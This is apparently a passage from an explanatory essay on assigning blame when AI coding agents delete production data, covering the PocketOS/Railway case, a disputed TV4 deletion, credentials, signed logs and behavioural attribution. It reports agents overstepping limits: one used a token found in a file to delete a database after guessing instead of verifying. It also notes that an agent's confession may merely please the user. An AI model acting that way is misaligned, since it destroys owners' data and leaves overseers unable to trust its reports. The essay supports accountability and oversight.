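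Accounts of the damage also differed. Crane said the backups were gone too. Railway later restored the data, and Abdelwahab explains that the deletion had only made the backups look unavailable. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) still describes "significant data loss" and attributes the harm to the agent's autonomous decision.

When Crane asked the agent what had happened, it wrote that it had "guessed instead of verifying" and broken every principle it was given. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* warns that such a statement may reflect patterns in training data or a tendency to please the user, so it might be weak evidence. Suppose an agent would confess to guessing 90 percent of the time if it had guessed, and 80 percent of the time if it had checked but reached the wrong conclusion. By Bayes' rule,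 the confession would raise the probability that it guessed from 50 percent to only 53 percent. A log of what the agent looked up before it sent the command would be much better evidence.

### When even the actor is in dispute

In October 2026, Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show* that an AI agent had deleted the final cut of a Swedish reality series. The broadcaster, TV4, denied it (Priestley, 2026, *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series*). TV4 blamed human error and a failed backup, which forced a full re-edit and delayed the premiere until 2027 (Prada, 2026, *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show's Entire Season*).

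This is closer to the laundry case, because the dispute is about who performed the act. TV4's denial is somewhat credible, since TV4 is in a good position to know and admitted to an embarrassing backup failure. Server records could be stronger evidence if they showed which account sent the delete command and whether a person or a program was using it. The failed backup matters in either case, since a working one would have saved the edit.

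### What credentials and signed logs can settle

An *agent identifier* is a label that distinguishes one agent from others, and ideally one run of an agent from another. A *credential* is a secret, such as a token or password, that the agent presents to prove it is allowed to act. If a person and an agent share a credential, the system they use may not be able to tell them apart. Railway handled the PocketOS command the same way it would have handled one from an ordinary script.

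Giving each agent its own credential makes the record more informative and lets the owner limit what the agent can do. Railway offers tokens for a whole account, a workspace or a single project. It also lets a user approve an agent's access to chosen projects without leaving a long-lived token on the computer. At AWS, a separate identity for Kiro could have distinguished its actions from the engineer's and given it fewer permissions.

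A credential shows who acted only if nobody but its owner uses it. The PocketOS agent used a token it found in a file, so a record of the token's owner would have pointed to the wrong actor. Short-lived credentials reduce this risk, because a token that expires in an hour is useless to an agent that finds it the next day.

In a *signed log*, the program that writes each entry adds a digital signature, a code calculated from the entry and a secret key, to protect the record. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signature, and changing even one character makes the check fail. If each entry also includes a code calculated from the one before it, removing an entry from the middle leaves the next entry with a code that doesn't match. These checks can't detect an entry that was wrong when it was written, as would happen if the logging program recorded the engineer's name for everything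 Kiro does.

Responsibility for the flash crash would still be disputed even with perfect records of this kind, because investigators already knew which accounts made the trades. Such records would help more in the TV4 case, where the main question is who acted. Investigating whose action changed the outcome also requires logs of what each agent knew, which permissions it had and what else the system would have allowed it to do.

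### Recognising an agent by its habits

When agents and people don't have separate credentials, an observer can use behaviour to help tell them apart. Abdelwahab notes that agents on Railway work faster than people and take more turns, so a rapid series of commands is evidence of an agent. A single deletion command doesn't show this pattern, so the observer would need the commands around it.

Software developers have a similar problem when a change to a program arrives under a person's name and they want to know which coding agent wrote it. Possible clues include the length of the description, the layout of the code and how the agent divides the work into smaller changes. Suppose agent A writes a long description for 60 percent of its changes and agent B for 10 percent. If the two were equally likely to have written a change before its description was considered, a long description makes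 A 86 percent likely to have written it.

Suppose a classifier learns on one project that agent A writes longer descriptions than agent B. On another project, a template might require everyone to write long descriptions, and the classifier would then attribute B's changes to A. Researchers should therefore test such classifiers on projects that were not in the training data. They should also include changes written by people and by unfamiliar agents, because someone other than A or B may have written the code.

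### Interested witnesses and selected cases

Almost everyone who explained these incidents had something at stake. Amazon sells Kiro and the cloud service that failed. Railway's account of the PocketOS deletion also promotes its tools for agents, and Crane had already contacted lawyers when he published his own account. The Financial Times relied partly on employees whose names and motives readers can't check. Admissions against a party's interest, such as Railway's acknowledgement that its tokens were confusing, deserve more weight, but they cover only part of what happened.

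People can agree on who caused an outcome and still be wrong. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) describes how Alexey Grigorev lost a website's live database while using Anthropic's Claude Code. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the automation misidentified which system was safe to delete. Grigorev accepted that he had relied too much on the agent and had removed safety checks, so there was no public dispute over blame. But his account doesn't show how often another agent, or a careful engineer, would have noticed the mistake before deleting anything.

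News stories are also a biased sample, because journalists are more likely to cover a deletion by an AI agent than one by an employee. If the press reported half of all deletions by agents and 1 percent of those by people, ten news stories of each kind would represent 20 deletions by agents and 1,000 by people. News stories alone therefore can't show whether agents or people are more dangerous. That would also require estimates of how many deletions went unreported and how much work each group did without an accident.
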